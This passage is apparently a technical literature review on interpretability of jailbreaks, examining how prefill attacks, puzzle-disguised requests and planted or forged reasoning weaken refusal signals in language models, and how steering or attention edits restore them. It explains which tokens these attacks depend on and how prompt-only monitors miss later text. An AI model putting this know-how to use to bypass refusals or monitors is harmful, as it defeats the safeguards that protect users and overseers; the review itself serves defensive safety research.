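This effect is large, but dilution probably doesn't explain it. With no puzzle, the reasoning was presumably about the harmful request, so a longer trace would add text about harm rather than dilute it. The three conditions also differed in more than length. The shortest removed the reasoning, and the longest added an instruction to work through the problem, which may itself encourage the model to comply.

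Other evidence on reasoning length is mixed. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short raised refusal rates in poorly aligned models, which agrees with the pilot. But Ri and colleagues found that forcing models to reason past their natural stopping point made little difference, and that turning on reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more.

The refusal scores that Yin and colleagues measured at each token are also evidence against an effect of length alone. As models reasoned about harmful requests, the score rose and then levelled off. In poorly aligned models it dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer, while in better-aligned ones, including Qwen3-Thinking, it dropped little or not at all. If length alone weakened the signal, the score should have declined gradually through the trace. These results are compatible with those of Zhao, Fu and colleagues if the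 content of the reasoning matters, because Yin and colleagues' models were reasoning about the request and Zhao, Fu and colleagues' models were reasoning about something else.

GPT-5-mini's reasoning-effort setting, which OpenAI describes as controlling how many reasoning tokens the model generates, provides another test of whether the attack depends on long reasoning. If it does, the attack should succeed more often at higher effort. On 50 HarmBench requests, it succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. The results differ by two to four requests, and each rate has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so they show no trend.

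That result is evidence against a strong effect of length in this model, but it doesn't rule one out. Zhao, Fu and colleagues say they are unsure whether the setting directly controls reasoning length. When the model had little room to reason, it may also have worked through the puzzle in its visible answer, which would still put a long stretch of harmless text before the harmful part.

Disguise may also matter. The refusal component fell as reasoning got longer for plain harmful requests as well as for those in the role-play template, so the decline doesn't depend on disguise. But the attack prompts were repeatedly revised, and in the published example that succeeded against GPT-5, the harmful request is part of the puzzle's subject matter. A model may represent such a request as less harmful from the start, regardless of how long it then reasons.

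The measurements therefore support a narrower claim than the dilution account. In Qwen3-14B, the refusal signal at the end of the reasoning is weaker when the model has written more about an unrelated puzzle. To find out whether length or content causes this, researchers would need to compare puzzle reasoning with the same amount of harmless text that sets no task, and with the same amount of reasoning about the request.

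### Which signal fades

Models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a fall in the refusal component could accompany a loss of either signal or both. Zhao, Fu and colleagues derived their direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, which by itself doesn't separate the two signals. The refusal score that Yin and colleagues used has the same problem, so its plateau could mean that the model was inclined to refuse throughout its reasoning, or only that it still registered the request as harmful.

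*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the refusal and harmfulness signals during jailbreaks, mainly in the chat models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It took a pair of directions for the prompt from the same token positions as Zhao, Huang and colleagues, and added a second pair for the response, using the average vector over its first 32 tokens.

The response directions come from three kinds of text: harmless answers, refusals of harmful requests, and harmful answers obtained by ablating the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction is the average for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers.

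They then read all four directions during successful attacks that gave the model a persona, had another model rewrite the request, or hid the request in computer code. The table summarises the readings at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Request | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Both signals in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low | High |
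| Rewritten request | Below harmless requests | High | High |
| Request hidden in code | Near harmless requests | Near harmless requests | Moderate |

The attacks therefore affect the prompt signals in different ways, but in every case the harmfulness signal was present once the model was writing the harmful content, even when the prompt had not triggered it. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects harmful content as it produces it, but too late to change its response. The prompt patterns were less distinct in Qwen-2.5-7B, where persona and rewritten requests had moderate to high readings on both the refusal and harmfulness directions.

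The response readings need some caution. Chua and colleagues read each type of request at the response token where its signal peaked, which makes the signals look stronger than they are on average. The two response directions also share a term, the average for harmful answers. The cosine similarity between them is positive in both models, so by their definitions refusals extend further along the harmfulness direction than harmful answers do. A high harmfulness reading in the response therefore doesn't distinguish a harmful answer from a refusal. This overlap may help explain why compliant answers also have high refusal readings.

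How far the harmfulness and refusal directions separate depends on the layer and the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions for the prompt are most similar around layer 12 of 32 and least similar in layers 20–28. The cosine similarity between the two directions for the response also falls, from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the prompt directions are nearly unrelated through most of the network, with similarities of 0.05 to 0.17, but the similarity between the response directions rises from 0.42 to 0.69 in late layers. Chua and colleagues report that the response directions separate in all five model families they tested, but this rise makes the claim hard to accept for Qwen.

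These results weakly suggest that the signal Zhao, Fu and colleagues saw fading is refusal rather than harmfulness. They took their direction near the end of the prompt. Chua and colleagues made the same comparison of harmful and harmless requests there in Qwen-2.5-7B and got a refusal direction almost unrelated to harmfulness. But Zhao, Fu and colleagues used a different model, Qwen3-14B, and took their readings from reasoning tokens, where the two signals may overlap more. Chua and colleagues also tested no reasoning models and no long contexts.

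The reasoning comes after the request, so it cannot change the harmfulness signal at the request's tokens, and neither can a prefilled answer. The reasoning may still affect how much of that information reaches later tokens, particularly those where the model stops working on the puzzle and turns to the request. Neither study measured the harmfulness direction at those tokens. If the harmfulness signal stayed high there while the refusal signal fell, the attack would resemble the persona attack on Llama. If both were low, it would be closer to hiding the request in code.

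## Where a prefilled answer breaks refusal

The simplest case of attacker text placed in a model's own output is a prefilled answer, usually a short phrase of agreement, in a chat model with no reasoning phase. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studies this attack in small open models to find out which tokens it depends on, and whether it suppresses a safety mechanism or only gives the model text to continue.

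The main experiments used four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Kwon counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Kwon also trained a linear probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the prompt.

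### A strong harm reading and no refusal

Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests when Kwon sent them normally, but only 3 of them when the answer began with the prefill. Refusals fell from 98% to 5% in the 3B model, from 63% to 0% in SmolLM2 and from 100% to 0% in Phi-3-mini. Two larger models refused slightly more often with the prefill, Qwen2.5-7B in 24% of cases and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium in 15%. In a sample of 50 prefilled answers from the 1.5B model, 48 were not refusals, and an automated check followed by a manual reading found harmful content in 45 of those.

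The probe's harm score for the prompt stayed high throughout. On a 0-to-1 scale, requests that the 1.5B model answered under attack averaged 0.975, compared with 0.966 for requests it refused without the prefill and 0.055 for harmless requests.

The prefill comes after the prompt, so the architecture guarantees that the harm reading at the last prompt token is identical with and without it, as Kwon notes. The two harm scores also cover almost the same requests, so they had little room to differ. The model refused every harmful request without the prefill and answered 97 of them with it. The experiment does show that these models build a strong harm reading and comply anyway.

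The probe could have learned to detect alarming vocabulary instead of harm. Kwon checked this with XSTest, where the probe's average score was 0.21 for harmless questions that sound dangerous and 0.49 for truly unsafe ones. The probe therefore detects more than vocabulary, but 0.49 is far below the 0.97 it gives AdvBench requests. It measures harm well only for requests phrased like the ones it was trained on.

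### A weaker prefill

When a prefill gets the model to answer nearly every harmful request, too few refusals remain to test whether the harm signal still affects the decision. So Kwon tried a noncommittal opening on 70 harmful requests. The model refused 41 and answered 29, and the harm score now helped predict which requests it refused. The score's AUROC was 0.63 at layer 12 and 0.72 at the best layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted the outcome no better than chance, and after adjusting for both, the harm score's AUROC was 0.73.

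Kwon concludes that the harm signal still feeds into the decision but that a strong prefill outweighs it. The evidence is modest. With 70 requests, the AUROC of 0.63 has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. The 0.72 is probably too high because it is the best result from many layers.

The same 70 requests, all harmful, allowed a search for a direction that separates refusing from complying. The best single direction reached an AUROC of 0.73, while a probe on the whole vector reached about 0.85. Adding the refusal direction to attacked answers restored at most 7% of refusals. These results fit the earlier evidence that refusal often involves more than one direction, although in SmolLM2 a single direction did as well as the full probe.

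### Restoring the harm signal

If the harm signal in the prompt has no effect on a prefilled answer, restoring it at the answer's tokens might bring back refusal. Kwon's bluntest test replaced the model's entire vector at the start of the response with the average vector from harmful prompts. The refusal rate returned to 97–100%, depending on the layer.

Kwon discounted that result because the average vector from harmless prompts had the same effect, and that vector has no harm signal to restore. More likely, any foreign vector at that point stops the model from continuing the prefill. The model can still attend to the request, so it then refuses as it normally would.

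A narrower edit changes the vector only along the harm direction. At layer 12 of the 1.5B model, this brought refusal back to 48%, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size. The random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so some did as well by chance. When Kwon calculated the direction from one set of requests and tested it on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. The edit raised refusals of harmless requests to only 12%. The harm direction therefore has a real effect on refusal, but a random edit of the same size would achieve about a third of that effect on average.

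Kwon then varied which tokens received the direction. The 22-token window covered the four-token prefill and the 18 tokens the model generated after it.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Strength | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 3% |
| Whole window | Normal | 41% |
| First half | Normal | 42% |
| Second half | Double | 6% |
| First token only | Normal | 9% |
| Whole window | Half | 0% |

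Adding the direction to the first half of the window worked as well as adding it to the whole window, while adding it to the second half had almost no effect, even at double strength. The bottom row shows that the strength at each token matters as well as the total. In further runs, adding the direction to only the first third of the window restored about as many refusals as adding it everywhere.

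The edit has to cover the attacker's prefill and the first few tokens after it, a narrower location than "the first half" suggests. When Kwon edited only the generated tokens and not the prefill, refusal stayed at 3% or less. Editing the prefill and just the first token after it gave 10% refusal, and continuing through the next few tokens gave 57%. The same edit restored 86% of refusals after a one-word prefill, but only 6–12% after a longer, more explicit one.

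The window is also short. It covers 22 tokens, or about a sentence, while a real answer may run to hundreds. An edit to the second half begins after the model has already generated about seven tokens. If Kwon's runs stopped at the end of the window, as those in a related experiment did, a refusal had only 11 tokens to appear in.

Refusal can also return much later. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, gave models long openings of harmful answers and then re-inserted the label tokens that normally begin the model's turn. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of requests after a 100-token harmful opening, but with the label re-inserted it refused over 95%, even after 500 tokens. Kwon's early window therefore marks where adding one direction works, not the last point at which a model can refuse.

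Zhang and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. Probes on the re-inserted label tokens were over 99.5% accurate, while probes on the last generated token did much worse. Information about harm is still available deep into a harmful answer, but it is hard to extract from the answer's ordinary tokens.

### Transplanting a refusing state

Kwon also tried giving an attacked run the internal state of a refusing one. For 260 harmful requests, Kwon averaged the 1.5B model's vectors over the first tokens it generated, once without the prefill, when it refused, and once with it, when it complied. The difference between the two averages is a vector that points from complying towards refusing:

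$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{refusing}} - \bar{h}_{\text{complying}}$$

Adding $d$ to the first half of attacked answers to 100 new requests raised refusal from about 0% to 74%. Adding it to the whole answer raised refusal to 78%, and adding it to only the first token raised it to 13%. A random vector of the same length restored no refusals. Results were similar on Phi-3-mini, with 69% refusal for the first half and 2% for the random vector.

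The vector $d$ restores refusal mainly on harmful requests. It restored 75% of refusals on these, but in Kwon's test on prefilled harmless requests it raised refusals only from 12% to 18%. This counts against the possibility that $d$ makes the model apologise whatever the request, which it might do because it contains everything that distinguishes writing a refusal from writing instructions, including the choice of words.

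The random control is weaker than it looks. Kwon argues that the transplant passes the control that ruled out the full-state patch, but that control used a state from harmless prompts, while the transplant's control used a random vector. A matching control would take the difference between the model's states on ordinary and prefilled answers to harmless requests, and add it to the state on harmful requests under attack. If this also restored refusals, the transplant would be undoing the prefill's influence in general, and the refusing state itself would matter less.

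### Cutting attention to the prefill

The prefill might directly influence only the first generated word, which then influences the rest, or the model might keep attending to the prefill as it generates. To test this, Kwon blocked the first few generated tokens from attending to the prefill.

In an attention head, the weight on token $j$ depends on its score $s_j$ relative to all the others:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

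Kwon added $\ln(1-\lambda)$ to the attention score $s_j$ of each prefill token, which multiplies $e^{s_j}$ by $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the prefill receives no attention, and its share goes to the other tokens. On average the prefill received about 8.2% of the attention, so $\lambda = 0.5$ would reduce its share to about 4.3%.

Cutting any attention might disturb the model, so the control removed the same amount of attention from other prompt tokens. Before running the experiment, Kwon wrote down the hypothesis, the conditions and the result that would refute the hypothesis. The table gives the results for 100 harmful requests to the 1.5B chat model.

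| Attention removed | Refusal | Answers with harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| To the prefill, early tokens | 24% | 18% |
| To the prefill, whole answer | 29% | 3% |
| To the prefill, late tokens | 4% | 53% |
| To other prompt tokens, early tokens | 1% | 50% |

Cutting early attention to the prefill raised refusal by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 12 to 30). The same cut raised refusals of harmless requests only from 0% to 4%. Halving the attention had no effect. Phi-3-mini showed the same pattern, with 25% refusals compared with 1% for the control.

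The cut can't change the first generated token, because the model predicts it from the prefill's last token. The experiment therefore tests how the prefill keeps suppressing refusal after the answer has started. What was cut explains at most part of this effect, since three-quarters of the answers still contained no refusal.

Cutting attention to the prefill throughout the answer reduced harmful content far more than it increased refusals. Only 3% of answers had harmful content, but just 29% were refusals, and most were neither. If the prefill worked mainly by suppressing a refusal the model was about to give, the cut should have produced more refusals.

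### Continuation or suppression

A prefill could break refusal by suppressing a safety mechanism that would otherwise have stopped the answer. Or it could make a matching continuation more likely, as any opening does in a model trained to predict the next token. Kwon separated these explanations by repeating the attention experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training and so has no trained refusal to suppress.

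The small base model wrote harmful content for 64% of requests. Cutting early attention to the prefill lowered this to 25%, while removing the same amount of attention from other tokens left it at 64%. In the 7B base model, cutting attention to the prefill lowered the rate from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% for the control. The cut removed about 61% of the harmful content in the small base model and about 65% in the chat version, so safety training made little difference to how much the answer depended on the prefill.

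This is good evidence for ordinary continuation. When the prefill's influence weakens, the chat model can return to refusing, while the base model's text only gets worse. The control still shows that continuation is enough to explain the dependence on the prefill, but it can't rule out suppression in the chat model, because the base model has no comparable refusal behavior to suppress.

Kwon looked for a safety-specific part by tracking next-token probabilities as the cut took effect. The measure divides the gain in probability for refusal words by the loss in probability for the compliant continuation:

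$$C = \frac{\Delta p_{\text{refuse}}}{-\Delta p_{\text{comply}}}$$

$C$ was 0.24 in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model, an eightfold difference, but the gap is smaller in absolute terms. The compliant continuation lost 5.6 points in the chat model and 17 in the base model, so refusal words gained roughly 1.3 points in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. Kwon interprets this as a small learned pull towards refusal on top of a mostly general effect, but concedes that the result doesn't show whether the prefill had been suppressing that pull. A more controlled test that changed only the input to the early MLP steps also lowered compliance in both models but produced almost no extra refusal.

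Research on individual attention heads suggests more of a competition between refusal and continuation. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a related attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that places text inviting a continuation just outside the user's turn. They switched off influential heads one at a time, calling a head a safety head if attacks then succeeded more often and a continuation head if attacks succeeded less often. Amplifying three safety heads fivefold in the Llama model cut attack success on AdvBench from 16% to 4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64%.

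Deng and colleagues describe this as a conflict between the model's drive to continue and its safety training. They partly built this opposition into their definitions by sorting the heads by their opposite effects on attack success. Their description is still compatible with Kwon's account, because two influences can compete over the next word without either one switching the other off. These experiments don't show that the attack weakens the safety heads.

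The safety heads also did different jobs in the two models. On the reply-inversion test, removing them cut the share of harmful requests that the Llama model identified from 89% to 52%, but left the Qwen model's share at 97%. Deng and colleagues conclude that in Qwen these heads mainly control refusal.

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026; a different Yang from the earlier ones) tracks both signals through the prefill itself, unlike the preceding experiments. It covers four chat models, with reasoning switched off in the two Qwen models. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an intermediate vector makes more likely later on. Words such as "sorry" and "cannot" served as the refusal signal, and words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" as the harmfulness signal. Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. Refusal fell to the level seen for harmless requests by the end of the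 prefill, while harmfulness stayed above that level and remained detectable as the model wrote its response.

That pattern suggests that the model still represents harm as it complies, but, as with earlier readings of the refusal component, part of the fall may reflect only the wording of the text. Kwon had the same problem with the reading along the harm direction at the start of the answer. A prefill lowered it from 2.80 to 0.22, but forcing the model to begin with an unrelated harmless remark lowered it further, to −0.82. Kwon therefore treats that reading only as an illustration.

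Yang, Zhao and Li's intervention is better evidence. They record both signals just before the prefill and push the refusal signal back up whenever it drops too low. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut attack success on StrongREJECT from 65.2% to 1.0%, while pushing along random directions cut it only to 49.5%. After a 500-token harmful opening, restoring the refusal signal cut success from 90.4% to 0.3%. But in Gemma 4, random directions worked almost as well, cutting success from 82.7% to 0.3%. As with Kwon's full-state patch, almost any disturbance seems to break the continuation in that model. In the other models, restoring refusal specifically mattered, which shows that the drop in the refusal signal is one of the steps by which the attack works, even if the prefill causes that drop only by making a different kind of text more likely.

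### What carries over to planted reasoning

Kwon's study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it includes no reasoning model. Kwon ran the full set of causal tests on only two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, and some results changed at 7 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5-7B chat model, cutting early attention to the prefill eliminated harmful content but left refusal at 20%, against 24% without the cut. However, Kwon reports failed controls as well as successful ones, and withdraws an earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm.

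Prefill attacks also work on large models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models and found that larger models were generally no more robust, though some large reasoning models partly resisted generic prefills. These results don't show whether the mechanism is the same in large models.

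Like a prefilled answer, planted reasoning can't affect a monitor that reads only the prompt's vectors, because text added after the prompt can't change them. Forged reasoning sits inside the prompt, so it can change what the monitor reads. Kwon's probe, a monitor of this kind, flagged every harmful request in the attacked set and none of the Alpaca requests. But it flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless questions, and it would miss many harmful requests phrased differently from those in AdvBench.

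The tendency to continue existing text should also carry over to reasoning models, since it appears in base models and developers build reasoning models on the same kind of next-token training. Experiments on chat models can't measure how much the reasoning phase adds to it. A model trained to build on its own reasoning may rely on planted reasoning in a way that it doesn't rely on the opening of an answer. A base model can't serve as the control for that, because it has no trained reasoning phase. A better comparison would run the same planted text through one model before and after its reasoning training.

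The conclusion about the early window most needs testing. A chat model normally settles on refusing or complying in the first words of its reply, but some reasoning models take much longer. Training can also change where in the reply the decision falls. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding whether to comply. The differences between this model and an unsafe version were spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe. In a model like that, text planted just before the decision might matter as much as text planted at the start.

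The attention result may not transfer to long reasoning traces either. Kwon's early cut covered only the first nine generated tokens, when the model had written little that could carry the prefill's content forward. In a long trace, the model soon restates and extends whatever an attacker planted, so cutting attention to the planted text might change little, because its content would still reach the answer through the model's own words. Researchers could test this by cutting attention from the answer to the planted text in some runs and to the model's own reasoning in others, with an equal cut elsewhere as the control.

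## Steering a model while its reasoning is kept, removed or replaced

When an attacker adds words to a model's output, the model's internal vectors at those and later tokens change too, so an experiment that only adds words can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the vectors. This is even harder in a reasoning model, because the vectors also determine which words the model writes next. Researchers can separate the two effects by steering the vectors while holding the reasoning text fixed, or by changing the text without steering the vectors.

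### The same refusals under five conditions

Yang, Meier and colleagues took 100 harmful requests that the distilled Llama 8B model had refused and steered the model away from refusal. They either kept its original reasoning, removed it so that the model answered from an empty reasoning phase, or had the model write new reasoning under steering. They also gave the new reasoning back to the model with steering switched off, so that only the reasoning text differed from the original run. The table gives the percentage of requests the model complied with.

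| | Original reasoning kept | Reasoning removed | Reasoning regenerated under steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | not reported | 48% |
| Steering | 39% and 43% | 70% | 94% |

The kept reasoning has two values because the researchers steered at two positions, the end of the instruction and the end of the reasoning.

When the original reasoning was kept, steering reversed about four refusals in ten. The text before the answer was unchanged, so the signal in the vectors affects refusal by itself. When the researchers removed the reasoning, steering reversed about seven in ten. Yang, Meier and colleagues conclude that the reasoning reinforces refusal.

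The table has no result for the unsteered model with its reasoning removed, which weakens that conclusion. The researchers chose requests that the model refused after reasoning, so it might have answered some of them without reasoning, even without steering. Other studies suggest that removing the reasoning doesn't usually raise compliance. For example, s1-32B complied less when Zhao, Fu and colleagues replaced its reasoning with a placeholder. But those studies tested whole sets of requests, not only the ones a model had refused, so their results can't replace the missing one.

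When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, compliance rose to 94%, 24 points higher than with no reasoning. The new reasoning therefore increased compliance beyond the effect of removing text that favoured refusal. In one published example, a request for a defamatory article, the model's original trace attributed the request to the user and included ethical concerns, whereas in the regenerated trace the model took on the writing task and included none.

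### How the text and the steering combine

Comparing the four corner cells of the table separates the effect of steering from the effect of the reasoning. Steering added 39 to 43 points with the original reasoning and 46 with the new reasoning. Replacing the original reasoning with the new reasoning added 48 points without steering and 51 to 55 with it. The two effects are about the same size and nearly additive.

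The results fit better if steering and the new reasoning push on the same quantity than if each works on its own random selection of requests. With separate random selections, using both would reverse about 1 − 0.61 × 0.52 = 68% of refusals, well below the observed 94%. Suppose instead that requests are spread evenly on a scale of resistance from 0 to 1, and that steering overcomes resistance up to 0.4, new reasoning up to 0.5, and both together up to 0.9. Compliance would then be 40%, 50% and 90%, close to what Yang, Meier and colleagues found.

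They describe refusal as jointly encoded in the vectors and the chain of thought. This means that the words already written keep producing vectors that favour refusal or compliance, and these can counteract an edit to the vectors. The text still acts only through the vectors, since a model can only use text by computing vectors from it.

Despite the title *Beyond a Single Direction*, the 94% suggests that one direction is nearly enough to steer refusal in the distilled Llama model when the model can rewrite its reasoning under steering, as it was in Qwen3-14B. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls a behaviour. It finds that one dimension is enough for safety refusals, although several distinct directions work about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even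 five dimensions were not enough. The fixed text seems to limit steering in the distilled Llama model more than the number of directions does.

### How firm the percentages are

Each percentage is the highest across the steered layers. A typical layer gave a lower rate, and different conditions may have peaked at different layers. With 100 requests, each rate also has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so the differences among 39%, 43% and 48% may be due to chance. The gaps between those rates and 70% and 94% are too large to be chance.

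The researchers labelled the answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, which matched their hand labels on 86% of 50 answers. If the classifier made mistakes at random on 14% of answers, no condition would be expected to exceed 86%, yet one reached 94%. The mistakes therefore probably cluster in certain kinds of answer. One published answer that counts as compliance names some general methods, then calls the request illegal and unethical and recommends studying defence. Hedged answers like this are probably more common when the original reasoning stays in place, so the figures of 39% and 43% may be too high.

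The original reasoning also didn't always argue for refusing. In another published example, the model worked through the harmful task at length, with only passing remarks about the law, before it refused. When steered, it gave an answer that largely followed the steps in that trace. The 39% therefore averages over traces that resist the request and traces that already contain much of the harmful material, where steering only has to get the model to repeat what it has written.

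### The new reasoning without steering

The condition with new reasoning and no steering is the closest test yet of planted reasoning on its own, because the model answers from a trace it would not have written without steering. The abstract says the text retains 48% of the effect, but 48% is the compliance rate itself, which is about half of the 94%.

So the planted reasoning changed the outcome in about half of the cases. In the other half, the model still refused after reading a complete line of reasoning towards compliance. Signals outside the planted text must have favoured refusal, most likely from the vectors of the request and the post-instruction tokens.

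The effect is larger than the one Peng and colleagues measured in the same model. The model lost about 22% of its safe answers when they started its reasoning with text from a less safe model, but it could still correct itself in the reasoning it wrote next. Yang, Meier and colleagues instead supplied a finished trace that the same model had written about the same request. Macar and colleagues found that sentences a model produces itself change its behaviour much more than sentences from elsewhere, so an attacker's text might have an effect smaller than 48%. The effect might also be larger, because nobody had optimised these traces to be persuasive.

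It is also unclear how much of the 48% depends on steering. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so each request had one trace and one answer. Had they sampled several traces, some would probably have led to compliance without steering, as happened with the identity theft request that Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the same model. Such a request could still be among the 100 if its single greedy trace ended in refusal. A second group of traces, sampled from the unsteered model, would show how often a change of text is enough by itself to produce compliance.

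Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the trace completely determined the outcome on some requests, whereas here it determined about half. The two results are compatible, since their clearest cases were borderline requests. When a model refuses more firmly, the vectors from the prompt may work against a planted trace that favours compliance.

### Two sources for the refusal direction

Yamaguchi and colleagues also edited the vectors of the same distilled model and three others, which gives a partial check on the steering results. They calculated two refusal directions for each model, both by comparing examples that reliably led to refusal with examples that reliably led to compliance. One direction used vectors averaged over the template tokens between the request and the reasoning, and the other used vectors averaged over all the reasoning tokens. The two directions generally had low cosine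 similarity, so the signal at the end of the prompt and the signal in the reasoning are largely different.

They then ablated one direction at a time and let the model write its reasoning and answer with the edit in place, as in the regenerated condition. The table gives the average compliance score, from 0 to 1, on 24 requests that all four models normally refuse.

| Model | Direction from the end of the prompt | Direction from the reasoning |
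|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B | 0.294 | 0.888 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.819 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.604 | 0.498 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.562 | 0.519 |

In the distilled Llama model, the direction from the reasoning gave a score close to Yang, Meier and colleagues' 94%. On a larger set of 487 requests, it cut refusals from 38.7% to 0.4%, while the direction from the end of the prompt cut them to 10.1%. In the other three models, the reasoning direction had no such advantage and did slightly worse on the 24 requests. A conclusion about where refusal is located in the distilled Llama model may therefore not apply even to another model distilled from the same teacher.

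The score of 0.294 is much lower than the 94% that Yang, Meier and colleagues reached by steering at the end of the instruction, but the two edits differ. Ablation reduces the refusal component to zero, while steering can push it below zero. The 24 requests were also harder, because four different models had to refuse each one.

In the published examples from the two distilled DeepSeek models, the reasoning normally opens by describing a troubling question the model has come across. After ablation, the model starts working on the question as its own. The same difference separated refusal from compliance in the experiment on opening sentences. Editing the vectors may therefore work partly by changing the first sentence, which then shapes the rest of the reasoning. That would help explain why steering worked much better when the model could write new reasoning.

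In GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, ablating the direction taken from the end of the prompt caused 39.9% of runs on the 24 requests to hit the token limit before finishing their reasoning, compared with 2.4% normally. Some of these runs were stuck in loops. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored unfinished runs as 0, so the average of 0.562 implies that the finished runs averaged about 0.94, which is almost full compliance.

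### Three directions in GPT-OSS-120B

GPT-OSS-120B, the larger model in the same family, showed similar behaviour in *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The paper combines steering with counterfactual prefilling, which replaces the model's reasoning with text it would not have written for that prompt. According to the abstract, the model has three separable directions, and steering along each has a different effect.

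| Direction | What it tracks | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | How harmful the request appears before the model deliberates | Behaviour shifts smoothly, but general abilities suffer at high strength |
| Refusal | The refusal itself | The model deliberates endlessly |
| Mismatch | Whether the reasoning fits the prompt | Lowered: immediate compliance. Raised: self-doubt and loops |

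The abstract gives no rates, sample sizes or steering strengths, so it is good evidence of what kinds of effects occur, but not of how large they are.

Other work is consistent with a harmfulness signal that precedes deliberation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal in chat models. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that, in Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, a harm direction still distinguishes harmful prompts before the model has written any reasoning. That method would miss a request whose harm becomes clear only after several steps of deduction. For GPT-OSS-20B, the undated web article *How Models Say No* reports that probes detect harmful content with 91% accuracy by layer 7 of 24, while refusal settles only around layer 20. Because a model passes through every layer for each token, this gap between layers doesn't show how many sentences of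 reasoning separate detecting harm from deciding whether to refuse.

Of the three directions, the refusal direction separated the model's states best, but steering along it was the least reliable way to change the outcome. A direction can separate refusals from compliance very well because it reflects a decision the model has already made, and changing it need not change that decision. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that its direction controls the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues' unfinished runs in GPT-OSS-20B suggest the same, though they ablated a direction and the study of the larger model steered along one.

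### What a mismatch direction could be

The mismatch direction depends on neither the prompt nor the reasoning alone, but on whether the two agree. The abstract doesn't explain how the researchers calculated it, but counterfactual prefilling makes a calculation like the following possible. Pair harmful and benign prompts with harmful and benign reasoning, which gives four combinations, and average the vectors for each. If the first letter stands for the prompt and the second for the reasoning, with $H$ for harmful and $B$ for benign, the mismatch direction is

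$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{h}_{HB} + \bar{h}_{BH}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{h}_{HH} + \bar{h}_{BB}\right)$$

Suppose one number in the vector averages 5 when the prompt and reasoning disagree and 1 when they agree, a difference of 4. If harmful and benign prompts both average 3 on this number, comparing them gives a difference of 0. The methods that produce harmfulness and refusal directions can therefore miss a strong mismatch signal.

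Mismatch also differs from CoTness. Planted text that argues for a harmful request could score high on both, since the model might represent it as its own reasoning and as text that doesn't fit the prompt.

### Does mismatch control whether reasoning wins?

*A Case Study* interprets the mismatch direction as a coupling mechanism. On this account, the model forms a quick impression of harm, reasons about the request, and then relies on one or the other, depending on the mismatch signal. In a simple version, the tendency to refuse is

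$$(1-g)\,h + g\,c$$

where $h$ is the first harm reading, $c$ is how strongly the reasoning favours refusal, and $g$ is the weight the model gives its reasoning. Suppose a request has a high harm reading, $h = 0.9$, but an attacker has planted harmless reasoning, so $c = 0.1$. If the mismatch signal is low and $g$ is 0.8, the tendency to refuse is 0.26. If the signal is high and $g$ is 0.2, it is 0.74. The same planted text succeeds or fails depending on the weight.

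This account could explain why planted reasoning works on some requests but not others, as in the distilled model. The combined experiment also supports it. Lowering the mismatch signal while supplying harmless reasoning made the model comply with harmful requests that it refused under either change alone, and this damaged the model's abilities less than steering refusal did.

The effect of lowering the signal alone is harder to explain with the formula. If the reasoning already favours refusal, with $c = 0.9$, the formula gives 0.9 whatever the value of $g$. A pure gate would therefore have no effect on harmful requests when the model's own reasoning agrees with its first impression, which should be the usual case given the GPT-OSS models' safety-policy training. However, the abstract reports that lowering the mismatch signal brought immediate compliance, without specifying whether this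 happened on harmful requests or with the model's own reasoning in place.

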